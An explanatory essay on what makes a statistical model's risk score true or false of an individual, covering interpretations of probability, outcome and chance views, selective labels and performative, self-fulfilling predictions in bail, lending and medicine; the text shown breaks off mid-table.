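# What makes a statistical model's prediction about an individual true or false

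## What a risk score says about a person

A risk score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that a statistical model assigns to a person for some outcome, such as dying within 90 days or committing another crime. Doctors, judges and public agencies use these scores when deciding whom to treat, detain or investigate. Statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what would make a score true or false of that person. Some think it depends on whether the outcome occurs. Others think each person has a true probability of the outcome, which the score may or may not match. Still others think the score describes a group the person belongs to, and some deny that it can be true or false at all.

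In May 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote in the New York Times that she carried a faulty copy of the gene BRCA1 and had chosen a preventive double mastectomy. "My doctors estimated that I had an 87 percent risk of breast cancer", she wrote, adding that the risk differs from woman to woman. The statistician Philip Dawid (2018) wrote in *On Individual Risk* that he thought the figure came from the website of the testing company Myriad Genetics, which gave carriers of a mutation in BRCA1 or BRCA2 "risks of up to 87%" of breast cancer by age 70. That figure is a frequency in a group, and Dawid asked whether Jolie or her doctor was right to read it as her individual risk. Jolie Pitt (2015) still read it that way two years later in *Diary of a Surgery*, where she wrote that the mutation gave her an estimated 87 percent risk.

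### Four readings of one number

Dawid's question is easier to handle using truth conditions. A statement's truth condition is what would have to be the case for it to be true. "Jolie carries a BRCA1 mutation" is true if she carries one and false if she does not, whether or not anyone has tested her, so the truth condition differs from the evidence. There are at least four ways to treat her sentence about the 87 percent, one of which is to refuse to give it a truth condition.

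On the hedged reading, the doctors were predicting that she would get breast cancer, and the number showed how strongly they asserted it. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin defended a similar account of "probably" in 1958. As Botting (2018) explains it, Toulmin holds that "it will probably rain" has the same content as "it will rain", but the speaker asserts it with reservations. Botting grants that people use the word this way but denies that this is what it means. Following John Searle, he argues that if "probably" meant "I assert guardedly", a past-tense sentence containing it would imply that somebody had made a guarded assertion at the time, and it does not.

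*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a risk score as a prediction of how likely an undesired outcome is if nobody intervenes. The doctors' hedged prediction about Jolie would then be that she would get breast cancer without surgery. She had the surgery, after which she put her chances at under 5 percent (DW, *Jolie has double mastectomy*, 2013), so nothing in her later life can confirm or refute the prediction.

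On the chance reading, 0.87 is a property of Jolie, as her blood type is. The sentence is true if her chance was 0.87 and false if it was 0.6. Her staying healthy would not refute it, because people with a chance of 0.87 sometimes stay healthy. Her remark that the risk differs from woman to woman fits this reading best. Its weakness is that nobody can look the chance up. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) warns that an individual patient's true probability cannot be observed directly, although the average over many similar patients can be estimated from how often the event occurs among them.

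On the frequency reading, 87 of every 100 women like Jolie develop the disease, which we could check just by counting. The newspaper sentence was looser here than its apparent source, which included the words "up to", covered two genes and stopped at age 70. The sentence also leaves open which women count as like her, a difficulty philosophers call the reference class problem.

Finally, the doctors may have been giving advice to treat the operation like a bet at odds of between six and seven to one. Dawid describes a related technical idea, the "expert assignment". A number is an expert assignment for you if, starting from ignorance and learning only that number, you should adopt it as the measure of your own uncertainty. Advice can be sound or reckless, but it is not obvious that it can be true or false.

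*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) answers Dawid's question with a qualified yes. On this account, Jolie was right to take the risk as hers, but the risk, like every probability, depends on a model and is constructed, not discovered. Someone who accepts the chance reading will find this too weak, because it gives up the idea that the risk is a fact in Jolie that the doctors could have gotten wrong.

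Ordinary people do not agree on what such a probability means either. Dawid recounts a 2005 survey in which the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in five cities what a 30 percent chance of rain tomorrow meant. Some in New York and Berlin thought three meteorologists in ten expected rain. Several in Amsterdam thought the figure was the amount of rain. Meteorologists normally mean that 3 in 10 days with weather like today's are followed by a rainy day.

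### From a record to a score, and from a score to a yes or no

A model computes a risk score from features, which are recorded facts about a person. Developers usually fit the model to past cases for which they have both the features and a label, a recorded stand-in for the outcome, such as an arrest when the outcome of interest is a crime. In logistic regression, a common type of model, the computer multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and uses an S-shaped curve to turn the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Developers fit the model by adjusting the weights until the scores of past people are as close as possible to their labels. The computer then calculates a new person's score from that person's features in the same way.

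*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes a profile that rated students for the risk that they were receiving a college grant improperly. It multiplied a factor for the type of education by the sum of two others, one for age combined with distance from the parents' home and one for age alone. If that sum was 50, a student at the lowest vocational levels (factor 1.2) scored 60, and a student in higher professional education (factor 1.0) scored 50. The scale ran to 180, so these scores were not probabilities. Fixed cut-offs turned them into categories: 40 to 59 was "Medium Risk", 60 to 79 "High Risk", and 80 or more "Very High Risk". The first student would therefore be rated "High Risk" and the second "Medium Risk" because of their type of education.

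Language models produce risk scores differently. In *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026), researchers told the model Qwen3-8B to answer POSITIVE if a patient was likely to survive beyond 90 days and NEGATIVE otherwise. They then measured the probability of each word as the model's next output and divided the probability of NEGATIVE by the sum of the two. If NEGATIVE had probability 0.30 and POSITIVE 0.10, the patient's risk score would be 0.75. The paper states that this calculation does not make the score a calibrated risk of death. The score primarily measures how likely the model is to output NEGATIVE rather than POSITIVE.

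A cut-off like the Dutch one is a threshold, and comparing a score with it gives a yes-or-no result called a classifier output. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026) argues that the choice of threshold should depend on the consequences of acting and of not acting. So whether someone is "high risk" depends on the threshold as well as on the person and the model. If an agency moves its threshold, some people become high risk or stop being high risk, though nothing about them has changed.

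### Measures on 100 people

The usual measures of a model's performance are all based on counts. Suppose a model has scored 100 people, and an evaluator later learns which of them had the outcome.

| Score | People | Had the outcome | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 9 | 21 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| All | 100 | 30 | 70 |

The base rate is the share of the whole group that had the outcome, here 30 percent. The scores are calibrated because the outcome occurred in 10 percent of the people with a score of 0.1, 30 percent of those with 0.3, and 80 percent of those with 0.8.

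With a threshold of 0.5, the model flags the 20 people in the 0.8 row. It flags 4 of the 70 people without the outcome, a false positive rate of about 6 percent, and misses 14 of the 30 who had it, a false negative rate of about 47 percent. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who had the outcome, here 16 of 20, or 80 percent. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 without changing any scores flags 50 people, 25 of whom had the outcome. The false positive rate rises to about 36 percent, the false negative rate falls to about 17 percent, and the positive predictive value falls to 50 percent.

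The Brier score evaluates predicted probabilities directly, without a threshold. *Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons* (2026) defines it as the expected squared difference between the outcome, coded 1 or 0, and the predicted probability. In the table, a person with a score of 0.8 contributes 0.04 if they had the outcome and 0.64 if they did not. The average over all 100 people is 0.14, and lower is better. Giving everyone the base rate of 0.3 would yield 0.21. Those uniform scores would also be calibrated, as Humpherys and Jones note of any model that gives everyone the overall rate. No fixed value marks a good Brier score, because even forecasts that match the true probability average 0.25 when that probability is one half.

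Four of the 20 people who scored 0.8 never had the outcome. For each of these four, the model was wrong on the hedged reading but right on the frequency reading, since 16 of the 20 had the outcome. On the chance reading, the table doesn't show whether it was right. The same counts could arise if all 20 had a chance of 0.8, or if 16 were certain to have the outcome and four were certain not to. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) makes the general point that observed outcomes alone cannot show whether people's true probabilities are intermediate or only zeros and ones.

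### "Will probably" and "probably did"

The evaluator in the example had to wait for the outcome, but many classifier outputs concern something already settled when the model runs, such as whether a tumour is present. In *Legal Probabilism*, the philosopher Susan Haack (2014) illustrates the difference with two phrasings. In "S will probably do X", the probability is "part of the content of the claim itself". In "probably, S did X", the claim is that S did X, and "probably" expresses our uncertainty about it.

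Courts make findings about both risks and facts. At a bail hearing, the court decides whether the accused has an elevated risk of fleeing. This finding is about a probability, so it is not shown to be mistaken if the accused does not flee. At trial, the court decides whether the accused committed the crime. If he did not, a guilty verdict is false, however strong the evidence looked. Toulmin's account would remove this contrast because it also treats a prediction as a guarded assertion that the event will happen. Anyone who accepts Haack's distinction must therefore reject Toulmin's account of predictions.

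Haack also doubts that our uncertainty about settled facts follows the rules of probability. The legal blog Schachtman Law quotes a 2011 draft in which she points out that the probabilities of a claim and its denial must add up to 1, but with no evidence either way, neither may be warranted to any degree. The blog replies that a statistic is the only evidence in some lawsuits, as when workers with colorectal cancer could offer only a relative risk from asbestos. Whether such naked statistical evidence can ever be enough is a separate dispute.

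The word "risk" often obscures whether a claim is about the present or the future. A student rated "Very High Risk" for holding a grant improperly either holds it improperly or does not. A typical output of the Classification of Violence Risk, a program whose results can inform civil commitment hearings, is instead a prediction that someone has a 26 percent likelihood of committing a violent act in the next several months.

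Confusing uncertainty about a present fact with a prediction can do harm, as a hypothetical example from Humpherys and Jones shows. A model gives a patient with chest discomfort a probability of 0.52 for reflux, 0.18 for muscle pain and 0.30 for three dangerous causes combined. These probabilities describe uncertainty about what is causing the discomfort now. The risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days is a prediction. To calculate it, the probability of each cause is multiplied by the rate of death or arrest among patients who have it, and the results are added, giving about 5.6 percent. A system that passes on only "reflux" assigns the patient the 0.1 percent risk of people who actually have reflux, which is more than fifty times too low.

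### What "probability" might mean

Each reading of Jolie's number depends on a view of what a probability is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) covers six main ones. On the classical interpretation, a probability is the share of equally possible cases in which the event happens. On the logical or evidential interpretation, it is the degree to which a body of evidence supports a claim, whatever anyone thinks. For subjectivists, it is a credence, meaning one person's degree of belief, which their betting odds can reveal. For frequentists, it is how often the event happens in a group or a long series of trials. On the propensity interpretation, it is the tendency of a particular set-up to produce an outcome, as arsenic tends to kill whoever swallows it. On the best-system view, probabilities are the numbers that appear in whichever overall theory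 of the world best combines simplicity, informativeness and fit with what happens.

The chance reading requires propensities or a best system, and the advice reading fits most naturally with credences. But choosing an interpretation does not by itself yield a number for Jolie. The philosopher of medicine Jonathan Fuller preferred credences to propensities for individual patients. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, a reply to him, objects that this leaves open the harder problem of which objective considerations should constrain the credence.

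## The view that the outcome makes a prediction true or false

The simplest account of what makes a prediction true is the outcome view, which does not use probability. On this view, "He will reoffend" is true if he reoffends and false if he does not. It is hard to dispute for classifier outputs about present facts. A laboratory's report that two DNA profiles match is true if they match, and a program's label of "tumour" on a scan is true if the patient has a tumour. If similar scans often show tumours, that may be a good reason to believe the label, but it does not make the label true.

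The psychologist Gordon Allport argued for this view in 1942, in a passage that Recht (2025) quotes in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. Allport wrote that even if 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular one has an 80 percent chance of reoffending. In his view, that delinquent has either "100% certainty of becoming a repeater or 100% certainty of going ...". Allport thought that someone who knew all the causes could predict the case perfectly, accidents aside. The outcome view does not depend on that belief, because even a coin that lands by pure chance lands heads or tails, and a call of "heads" is then right or wrong.

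Researchers who test predictions usually judge them by the outcome. Recht describes a 1928 study in which the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave men before the Illinois Parole Board one point for each favourable factor out of 21, such as age and work history. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, one committed another crime. Of the 25 with fewer than five, 19 did. Two prison psychiatrists had also sorted the men. They were correct for 85 and 80 percent of the men they thought unlikely to violate parole, and Burgess's rule of ten points or more was correct for 86 percent. Each percentage is the share of predictions that came true. Someone who thinks that a man's chance of reoffending makes the prediction true can use the same figures, but only as indirect evidence.

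On this view, a prediction needs a deadline. Without one, "he will reoffend" cannot turn out false until the man dies. In practice, the prediction is that he will reoffend within, say, two years.

### Whether the claim is true when someone makes it

A parole board acts before the outcome occurs, so it matters whether the prediction that a prisoner will reoffend is already true at the hearing. Aristotle raised this problem in chapter 9 of *On Interpretation*. Suppose there will be a sea battle tomorrow. Then "there will be a sea battle tomorrow" seems to be true today, and it was true yesterday that the battle would happen. Nobody can change what was true yesterday, so it seems that nobody can now prevent the battle. The same reasoning works if there will be no battle, so planning is pointless either way. By this argument, if "he will reoffend" is true at the hearing, supervising the prisoner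 is pointless too. Aristotle rejected the conclusion, and on the traditional reading he did so by denying that the statement is true or false beforehand.

William of Ockham, in the fourteenth century, rejected a different step of the argument. Yesterday's statement was true only because of what happens tomorrow, so its truth is not a settled fact about the past, as an earlier battle is. The prediction's truth depends on what the parolee does and does not make him do it. Ockham's answer keeps the outcome view in its plainest form, in which the prediction is already true or false at the hearing but nobody there knows which.

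In 1920 the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz proposed a third truth value for statements about an open future, midway between true and false and usually written ½. In his system "A or B" takes the higher of the two values and "A and B" the lower. If "he will reoffend" has the value ½, then so does "he will reoffend or he will not", which cannot be false, and so does "he will reoffend and he will not", which cannot be true. Łukasiewicz later allowed infinitely many values between 0 and 1, but these degrees of truth combine differently from probabilities such as risk scores. If two unconnected defendants each have a score of 0.5, the probability that both will reoffend is 0.25, while Łukasiewicz's rule gives 0.5.

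In 1970 the philosopher Richmond Thomason found a way to leave the future open without these results, using a logical technique called supervaluation. On his account, a statement about the future is true now if it is true in every course of events still possible, false if it is false in all of them, and otherwise neither. "He will reoffend or he will not" is true in every course, so it is true now, although neither half is true now. Once he has reoffended, every remaining course contains the offence, so it is then true that he was going to reoffend.

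Ockham and Thomason therefore give the same verdict on the prediction afterwards, so an evaluator who checks parole predictions two years later can ignore their dispute. A parole board cannot ignore it so easily, because on Thomason's account, a board that asserts "he will reoffend" while both courses remain open is asserting something that is not true, whatever he goes on to do. "There is a tumour in this scan", by contrast, is already true or false when someone asserts it.

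### Scores as distances from the truth

Most models produce scores, and a score of 0.6 is neither a claim that the man will reoffend nor a claim that he will not. The outcome view can still apply to the score by treating it as an estimate of a truth value, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The philosophers James Joyce, in a 1998 paper, and Richard Pettigrew, in a 2016 book, developed this idea for credences, or degrees of belief. On their account, a credence is better the closer it is to the truth value. Squared error, which the Brier score averages, is one measure of this distance. If the man reoffends, a credence of 0.6 has a squared error of 0.16 and a credence of 0.4 has one of 0.36. If he does not, the errors are reversed.

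The idea has some force even for a single case. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.6 to "he will reoffend" and also 0.6 to "he will not". Whatever happens, the squared errors will be 0.16 and 0.36, which total 0.52. Giving 0.5 to both would have made the total 0.50. Joyce generalised this into an argument that credences should obey the rules of probability, because for anyone who breaks the rules, some other set of credences would be closer to the truth in every possible case. The argument doesn't rely on chances or on groups of similar people.

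Neither outcome refutes a forecast of 0.6 that a man will reoffend. The statement "He will reoffend" is false if he does not, but the forecast of 0.6 has some error either way. If truth requires an exact match with the outcome, the forecast is false whatever he does, and under any looser standard it is unclear how much error makes it false. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* asks how a forecast of 0.6 differs from one of 0.9 when the event either happens or does not. It answers in terms of calibration, in the broad sense that the forecasts in a set should add up to the number of events that occur. For a set containing one person, only a forecast of 0 or 1 can meet this standard.

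Pettigrew and Joyce can reply that an estimate does not have to be exactly right to be good. But if we judge closeness one case at a time, a reckless forecaster who gives everybody a 1 is perfectly accurate about every person who reoffends. To explain why 0.6 might still have been the better forecast, we have to consider how it would do on average. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, show that if the event has probability p and the forecast is f, the expected squared error is (p − f)² + p(1 − p). With p at 0.6, a forecast of 0.6 has an expected error of 0.24 and a forecast of 1 has 0.40. The cautious forecast does better, but the comparison relies on p, the kind of probability that the outcome view was meant to do without. Someone who takes p to be the forecaster's own credence can say only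 that 0.6 was the best forecast given what the forecaster believed.

The measure of distance matters too. If we use the absolute difference between forecast and truth value instead of its square, a forecaster whose credence is 0.6 expects an error of 0.48 from reporting 0.6 and 0.40 from reporting 1. Forecasters would then minimize their expected error by rounding their forecasts to 0 or 1. Because the outcome doesn't determine which measure to use, Joyce and Pettigrew have to argue for squared error, or something like it, on general grounds.

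### People whose outcome never arrives

In the cases so far, the outcome eventually became known, but often a decision based on the prediction prevents this. A man whom Burgess's board kept in prison could not violate parole, and a defendant held in jail until trial cannot skip court. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) calls such data selectively labelled, because earlier human decisions determine whose outcomes we observe.

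Taken literally, the outcome view makes the prediction "he will reoffend on bail" false of everyone kept in jail. Suppose a model identifies all and only the defendants who would reoffend on bail, and a court detains them all. None of them reoffends on bail, so all of the model's warnings are false. It seems more sensible to call these predictions void, as bookmakers do with bets on a horse that never starts. But then, on the outcome view, the predictions are neither true nor false for the people they affected most.

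Evaluators can partly make up for unseen outcomes when they study groups. Suppose 100 defendants look identical on paper. Judges release 60, of whom 12 miss their court date, and detain 40. If the judges had released all 100, between 12 and 52 would have missed court, depending on how many of the 40 did. If the 40 had missed court at the same rate as the 60, the total would have been 20. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that this assumption is shaky because the judge may have noticed something in court that isn't in the record. Without the assumption, the paper's method yields only a range for some measures of error. To get a single figure, it assumes that the unseen outcomes are missing at random among people with the same record, and that defendants with every kind of record have some chance of release.

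*The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a method called contraction, which uses differences in leniency between judges. Suppose two judges each receive 100 similar cases, and one releases 90 defendants while the other releases 80. The evaluator has the model pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 and removes them, leaving 80 people whose outcomes are all on record. If fewer of these 80 fail than of the strict judge's 80, the model has chosen better at the same release rate. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues also used differences between judges in a 2018 study of bail in New York City, and concluded that a model could reduce crime without raising the number of people in jail. Both studies compare policies, so they don't establish whether "he would have reoffended" was true of any particular man in jail.

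Contraction also cannot help when every judge detains a certain kind of defendant. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) suggests adding the experts' shared judgment to the data in such cases, provided that their agreement comes from expertise. This may well improve the model, but it tests the prediction against the experts' opinion instead of the outcome, and so abandons the outcome view for those cases.

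The decision also affects the outcomes of people who are released. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the steps in a bail decision. The judge decides whether to set bail and how much, and the defendant manages to pay or stays in jail. Someone who has paid has a financial reason to return to court. A woman who returns with 5,000 dollars at stake might not have returned with nothing at stake, but an evaluator sees her outcome under only one arrangement.

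### Predictions that change what they predict

A prediction can also change the outcome while leaving it observable. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that estimates an elevated risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls such predictions performative. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) models the probability of the outcome as depending on both the person's features and the prediction they receive, so the same applicant has one probability of default for each prediction the bank might make.

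An applicant might default at a high interest rate and repay at a low one. If the bank sets the rate according to its prediction, he will do whatever it predicts. On the outcome view, either prediction would be true if the bank made it, so the view gives the bank no basis for choosing between them. A parole board might also supervise only the people it expects to reoffend, and have to make a prediction about a man who will reoffend unless supervised. If it predicts that he will reoffend, it supervises him and he doesn't, and if it predicts that he won't, it leaves him unsupervised and he does. The board cannot make a true prediction about whether he will reoffend, even if it knows how he would behave with and without supervision.

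The same difficulty can arise when the prediction is a probability instead of a yes or no. Boeken and colleagues define a forecast as correct if it equals the probability that results from issuing it. They then describe a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a large Covid-19 outbreak exceeds one half. In their simplified example, an outbreak occurs exactly when there is no distancing. A forecast above one half therefore makes the probability of an outbreak 0, and a forecast of one half or less makes it 1, so no forecast is correct.

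Perdomo and colleagues instead look for models that are performatively stable. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest expected error, among all the models the developer could have chosen, on the data that result from deploying it. If the developer retrains it on those data, the result is the same model. Their example is a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the score. To adapt it to loans, suppose the default rate among a bank's riskier-looking applicants is 0.70 plus one fifth of the amount by which their score exceeds 0.5. If the bank gives them a score of 0.70, 74 percent default. If it then retrains and gives them 0.74, 74.8 percent default. With further retraining, the scores settle at 0.75, where 75 percent default.

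A score somewhat higher than the stable one would be more accurate on average. A score of 0.83 would push the default rate to about 77 percent, and the expected squared error would fall from 0.188 to 0.183. The error would fall even though the bank was overstating the risk, because a more lopsided outcome is easier to predict. A bank that cared only about accuracy would therefore have reason to exaggerate, and a few more applicants would default as a result. Perdomo and colleagues call the most accurate choice performatively optimal, and prove that optimal and stable models lie close together under certain conditions on the error measure and on how strongly people respond.

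Later work gives reason to doubt that a stable model can substitute for a true one. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes stability as optimality that the data from the model's own use cannot refute. This is a much weaker property than truth, as the applicant with two self-fulfilling predictions shows. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives an example in which no stable model exists, and cites a proof that finding a single stable model can be computationally intractable even when one exists. The paper proposes drawing a model at random from a suitable mixture each time. Such mixtures are stable on average, but each student responds to the prediction of the model drawn, so the guarantee applies to the population and not to each student's prediction.

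The most troubling cases come from medicine, where a prediction can come true through harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It decides to treat only those who a model predicts will live longest. The model uses tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but their tumours also respond better to radiotherapy. The paper gives no figures for this example, so the following ones are invented to fit it, with a treatment cut-off at a 0.5 predicted probability of surviving six months.

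| Tumour | Patients | Model's survival score | Alive at six months, everyone treated | Alive at six months, model decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 100 | 0.6 | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing | 100 | 0.4 | 40 | 20 |

Patients with slow-growing tumours still receive radiotherapy, which does nothing for them. Patients with fast-growing tumours, whom it would have helped, do not receive it, and 20 more of them die within six months. Yet the model seems to improve. Its output "will not survive six months" was true of 60 of the 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and is now true of 80. Its AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. AUC, a common measure of performance, is the probability that the model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, with ties counting half. On the outcome view, 20 more predictions are true, which is correct, but they are true because the hospital acted on them.

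A calibration check would detect the problem in this example, since only 20 percent of the patients with a score of 0.4 now survive. But retraining the model in response would make things worse. The new model would give those patients a score of 0.2, the hospital would still withhold treatment, and 20 percent would survive. Because the model would then be calibrated and its scores stable, the harm would be permanent. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a related result for a simple setting in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. If the original model is calibrated both before and after the hospital starts using it, then it either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. They also describe the reverse case, in which doctors use a model's scores to give high-risk patients an effective treatment.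 Fewer of the model's warnings then come true and its AUC drops, so a hospital that monitors only accuracy withdraws a model that was saving lives.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* raises a similar worry about a rule that withholds ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, from patients with a predicted survival below 10 percent. Patients who have had stem-cell transplants might fall below that threshold and stay there even if ECMO improved enough to save them. Nobody would notice the improvement, because none of these patients would receive the treatment.

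A prediction can make an outcome unreliable as evidence without changing it. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* separates prophecies that transform the outcome from those it calls operative, which change only how the outcome comes about. Suppose doctors judge a patient's condition hopeless and withdraw treatment, and she dies of the withdrawal. The prediction that she would die was true whether or not she would have died anyway, but her death is no evidence that the judgment was sound. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that developers could give less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and look for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prognosis. This would help a model learn, but it would leave fewer outcomes to test the model against.

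### Reading the prediction as conditional

The natural reply to all these cases is that the prediction was conditional from the start. Recht points out that Paul Meehl, the psychologist who made the best-known case for statistical prediction, asked about the effects of actions, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend if the board releases him, or whether a depressed patient will commit suicide if no hospital admits her. The triage score of Imai and colleagues is also conditional, because it estimates the risk of a bad outcome if nobody intervenes.

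Boeken and colleagues show formally how it helps to issue a separate forecast for each action that somebody might take in response. In the Covid-19 example, the forecasts are "an outbreak is certain without distancing" and "there will be no outbreak with distancing". Both are correct whatever the government does. In the radiotherapy example, a patient with a fast-growing tumour would have two scores, 0.4 with treatment and 0.2 without, and a doctor who saw both would treat the patient. The method works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the action. If hearing a grim forecast makes a patient stop eating, a forecast conditional on treatment alone is still performative.

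A conditional prediction must also state its condition, and several are possible. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) considers a score that estimates what would happen if nobody had deployed the model and doctors or judges had carried on as before. For a patient with a fast-growing tumour in the hospital above, that score is 0.4, because the old policy was to treat everyone. If the old policy had been to treat no one, the score would have been 0.2. A doctor who sees only "40 percent" beside a patient's name cannot tell which condition the prediction is based on.

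The problem with this reply is that nobody ever sees what would have happened under the action not taken. Boeken and colleagues distinguish forecasts that are correct for actions people might take from forecasts that are correct for actions nobody will take, and they show what can go wrong with the unobserved ones. In a medical version of their example, two treatments have recovery rates of 50 and 25 percent. The doctor chooses the treatment with the higher forecast, and the forecaster's pay depends on squared error. If the forecasts are honest, the patient gets the better treatment and the forecaster's expected error is 0.25. If the forecaster reports 20 percent for the better treatment, the patient gets the worse one and the expected error falls to 0.19, because a 25 percent chance of recovery is easier to forecast than a 50 percent chance. The forecast for the treatment the patient receives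 is correct, and the false one is never tested. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot rule out this kind of manipulation in general. One of their solutions is to reward the forecaster for how well the patient does.

Experiments can show how a group of patients would have fared under the alternative they did not receive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend trials that give the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and not to others, and then compare how their patients fare. But most data do not come from such trials. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, notes that evaluators usually work with data from the decision system they hope to improve. Even a large randomised trial yields only an average for each of its two groups. Each patient is in one group, so the trial does not show how she would have fared in the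 other.

Predictions about what would have happened pose a harder form of Aristotle's problem for the outcome view. Tomorrow will settle whether there is a sea battle, but nothing will settle whether a man whom the court detained would have reoffended if released. David Lewis held that if such a man might have reoffended and might not have, then "he would have" and "he would not have" are both false. Robert Stalnaker, using the same supervaluations as Thomason, held that one or the other must be true but that it can be indeterminate which. On Lewis's account, a court relies on a falsehood whether it detains the man because "he would reoffend" or releases him because "he would not". A true prediction about him, if there is one, would have to be something like "there is a 60 percent chance that he would", and no event in his life will show that number to be right or wrong.

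## The view that each person has a true probability

The chance view extends the chance reading of Jolie's 87 percent to scores in general. On this view, a score of 0.6 is true of a man if his chance of reoffending is 0.6, whether or not he reoffends.

Officials sometimes defend their models by appealing to this view. Austria's public employment service developed a logistic regression model to help allocate job training. The service told critics that the model's prediction follows "the real chances on the labour market as far as possible" (quoted in Höltgen and Williamson, 2024, *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*). This defence works only if each jobseeker has a true probability for the model to follow.

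### Propensities and chances

Karl Popper championed propensities in the 1950s. According to *Karl Popper's Propensity Interpretation of Probability*, he sometimes took a propensity to show itself in the frequency of a result over a long run of trials, and sometimes in the result of a single trial. Only the single-trial account gives one prisoner a chance of his own, but it seems circular. We can explain fragility without using the word, by saying that a fragile glass breaks when dropped. But a propensity of 0.6 to reoffend and a propensity of 0.9 both show themselves in either an offence or no offence. To say how they differ, we have to mention probabilities, which propensities were supposed to explain.

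The long-run account is hard to apply to people because a trial can change the person. Dawid imagines a student who can resit an exam without limit, and who loses confidence with each failure and gains it with each pass. He models the student as an urn that starts with one ball for passing and one for failing. After each draw, the ball goes back in with another of the same colour. The chance of failing the first attempt is 1/2, and after one failure it is 2/3. Over many attempts the share of failures approaches a limit, which can be anywhere between 0 and 1 and depends largely on the early draws. A student who ends up failing 90 percent of the time still had a 1/2 chance of failing the first attempt. Dawid sees the same difficulty in criminal careers, where one offence may make the next more likely.

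Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, left chance undefined and described how knowing a chance should affect our beliefs. Under his rule, the Principal Principle, if you are sure that the chance of an event is x, your credence in the event should also be x, whatever other admissible evidence you have. Evidence is admissible if it bears on the event only by bearing on its chance. Suppose you are sure that a coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads at noon. If you learn that it landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses and you remain sure of the chance, your credence should stay at 50 percent. If a reliable witness tells you in the afternoon that the noon toss landed heads, your credence should rise to nearly 100 percent, because the report is inadmissible.

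Someone who doesn't know the chance of an event should average the possible chances, weighting each by their credence in it. In Lewis's example, you have credence 0.27 that a coin's chance of landing heads is 50 percent, 0.22 that it is 35 percent and 0.51 that it is 80 percent, so your credence in heads should be 0.62.

This explains why a true score would be worth having, but it also makes a true score hard to achieve. Lewis generally counts everything that has happened so far as admissible, including any detail of the set-up, "no matter how hard it might be to discover". A man's chance of reoffending therefore reflects every fact about him up to today, whether or not anyone recorded it. If learning that he lost his job last week should move a judge away from a score of 0.4, then 0.4 was not his chance.

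Chances also change over time. Lewis imagines someone who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at every fork. Her chance of reaching the centre by noon might be 42 percent at the start, 26 percent at 11:30 after some bad turns, and 78 percent at 11:45. Once she arrives, it is 100 percent and stays there, because "What's past is no longer chancy". On this view, a score between 0 and 1 can be a true chance only if it is about the future. If a patient has a tumour now, the chance that it is present now is 1, and if the patient has none, the chance is 0. A score of 0.8 for "there is a tumour in this scan" is therefore false either way, so a believer in chance has to read it as a credence.

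### A person's chance and the probability given a record

Machine learning researchers often assume true probabilities without saying whether they mean chances in Lewis's sense. Dwork and colleagues describe Nature as selecting a probability for each individual and then drawing the outcome from it. Höltgen and Williamson cite a popular deep learning textbook, which says that ideally "we would like to match the true data-generating distribution". This is a supposed probability distribution over features X and outcomes Y from which past and future cases come. It fixes P(Y=1 | X=x), the probability of the outcome given the recorded features x. A perfect model would give each person the probability for their features, but that number need not be the person's chance.

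Suppose a model of reoffending uses only age and past convictions. It gives 1,000 men a score of 0.4, and 400 of them reoffend. The developer then adds employment to the model. Of the 500 men with a job, 50 reoffended, and of the 500 without one, 350 did. The new model gives the men with a job a score of 0.1 and those without one a score of 0.7. If nothing else about the men affects whether they reoffend, these scores are their true probabilities, and 0.4 was not the true probability for any of them, even though 40 percent reoffended.

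More probably something else does matter. The next table adds whether each man drinks heavily.

| Recorded besides age and convictions | Men | Reoffended | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 400 | 0.40 |
| Job | 500 | 50 | 0.10 |
| No job | 500 | 350 | 0.70 |
| Job, does not drink heavily | 450 | 9 | 0.02 |
| Job, drinks heavily | 50 | 41 | 0.82 |
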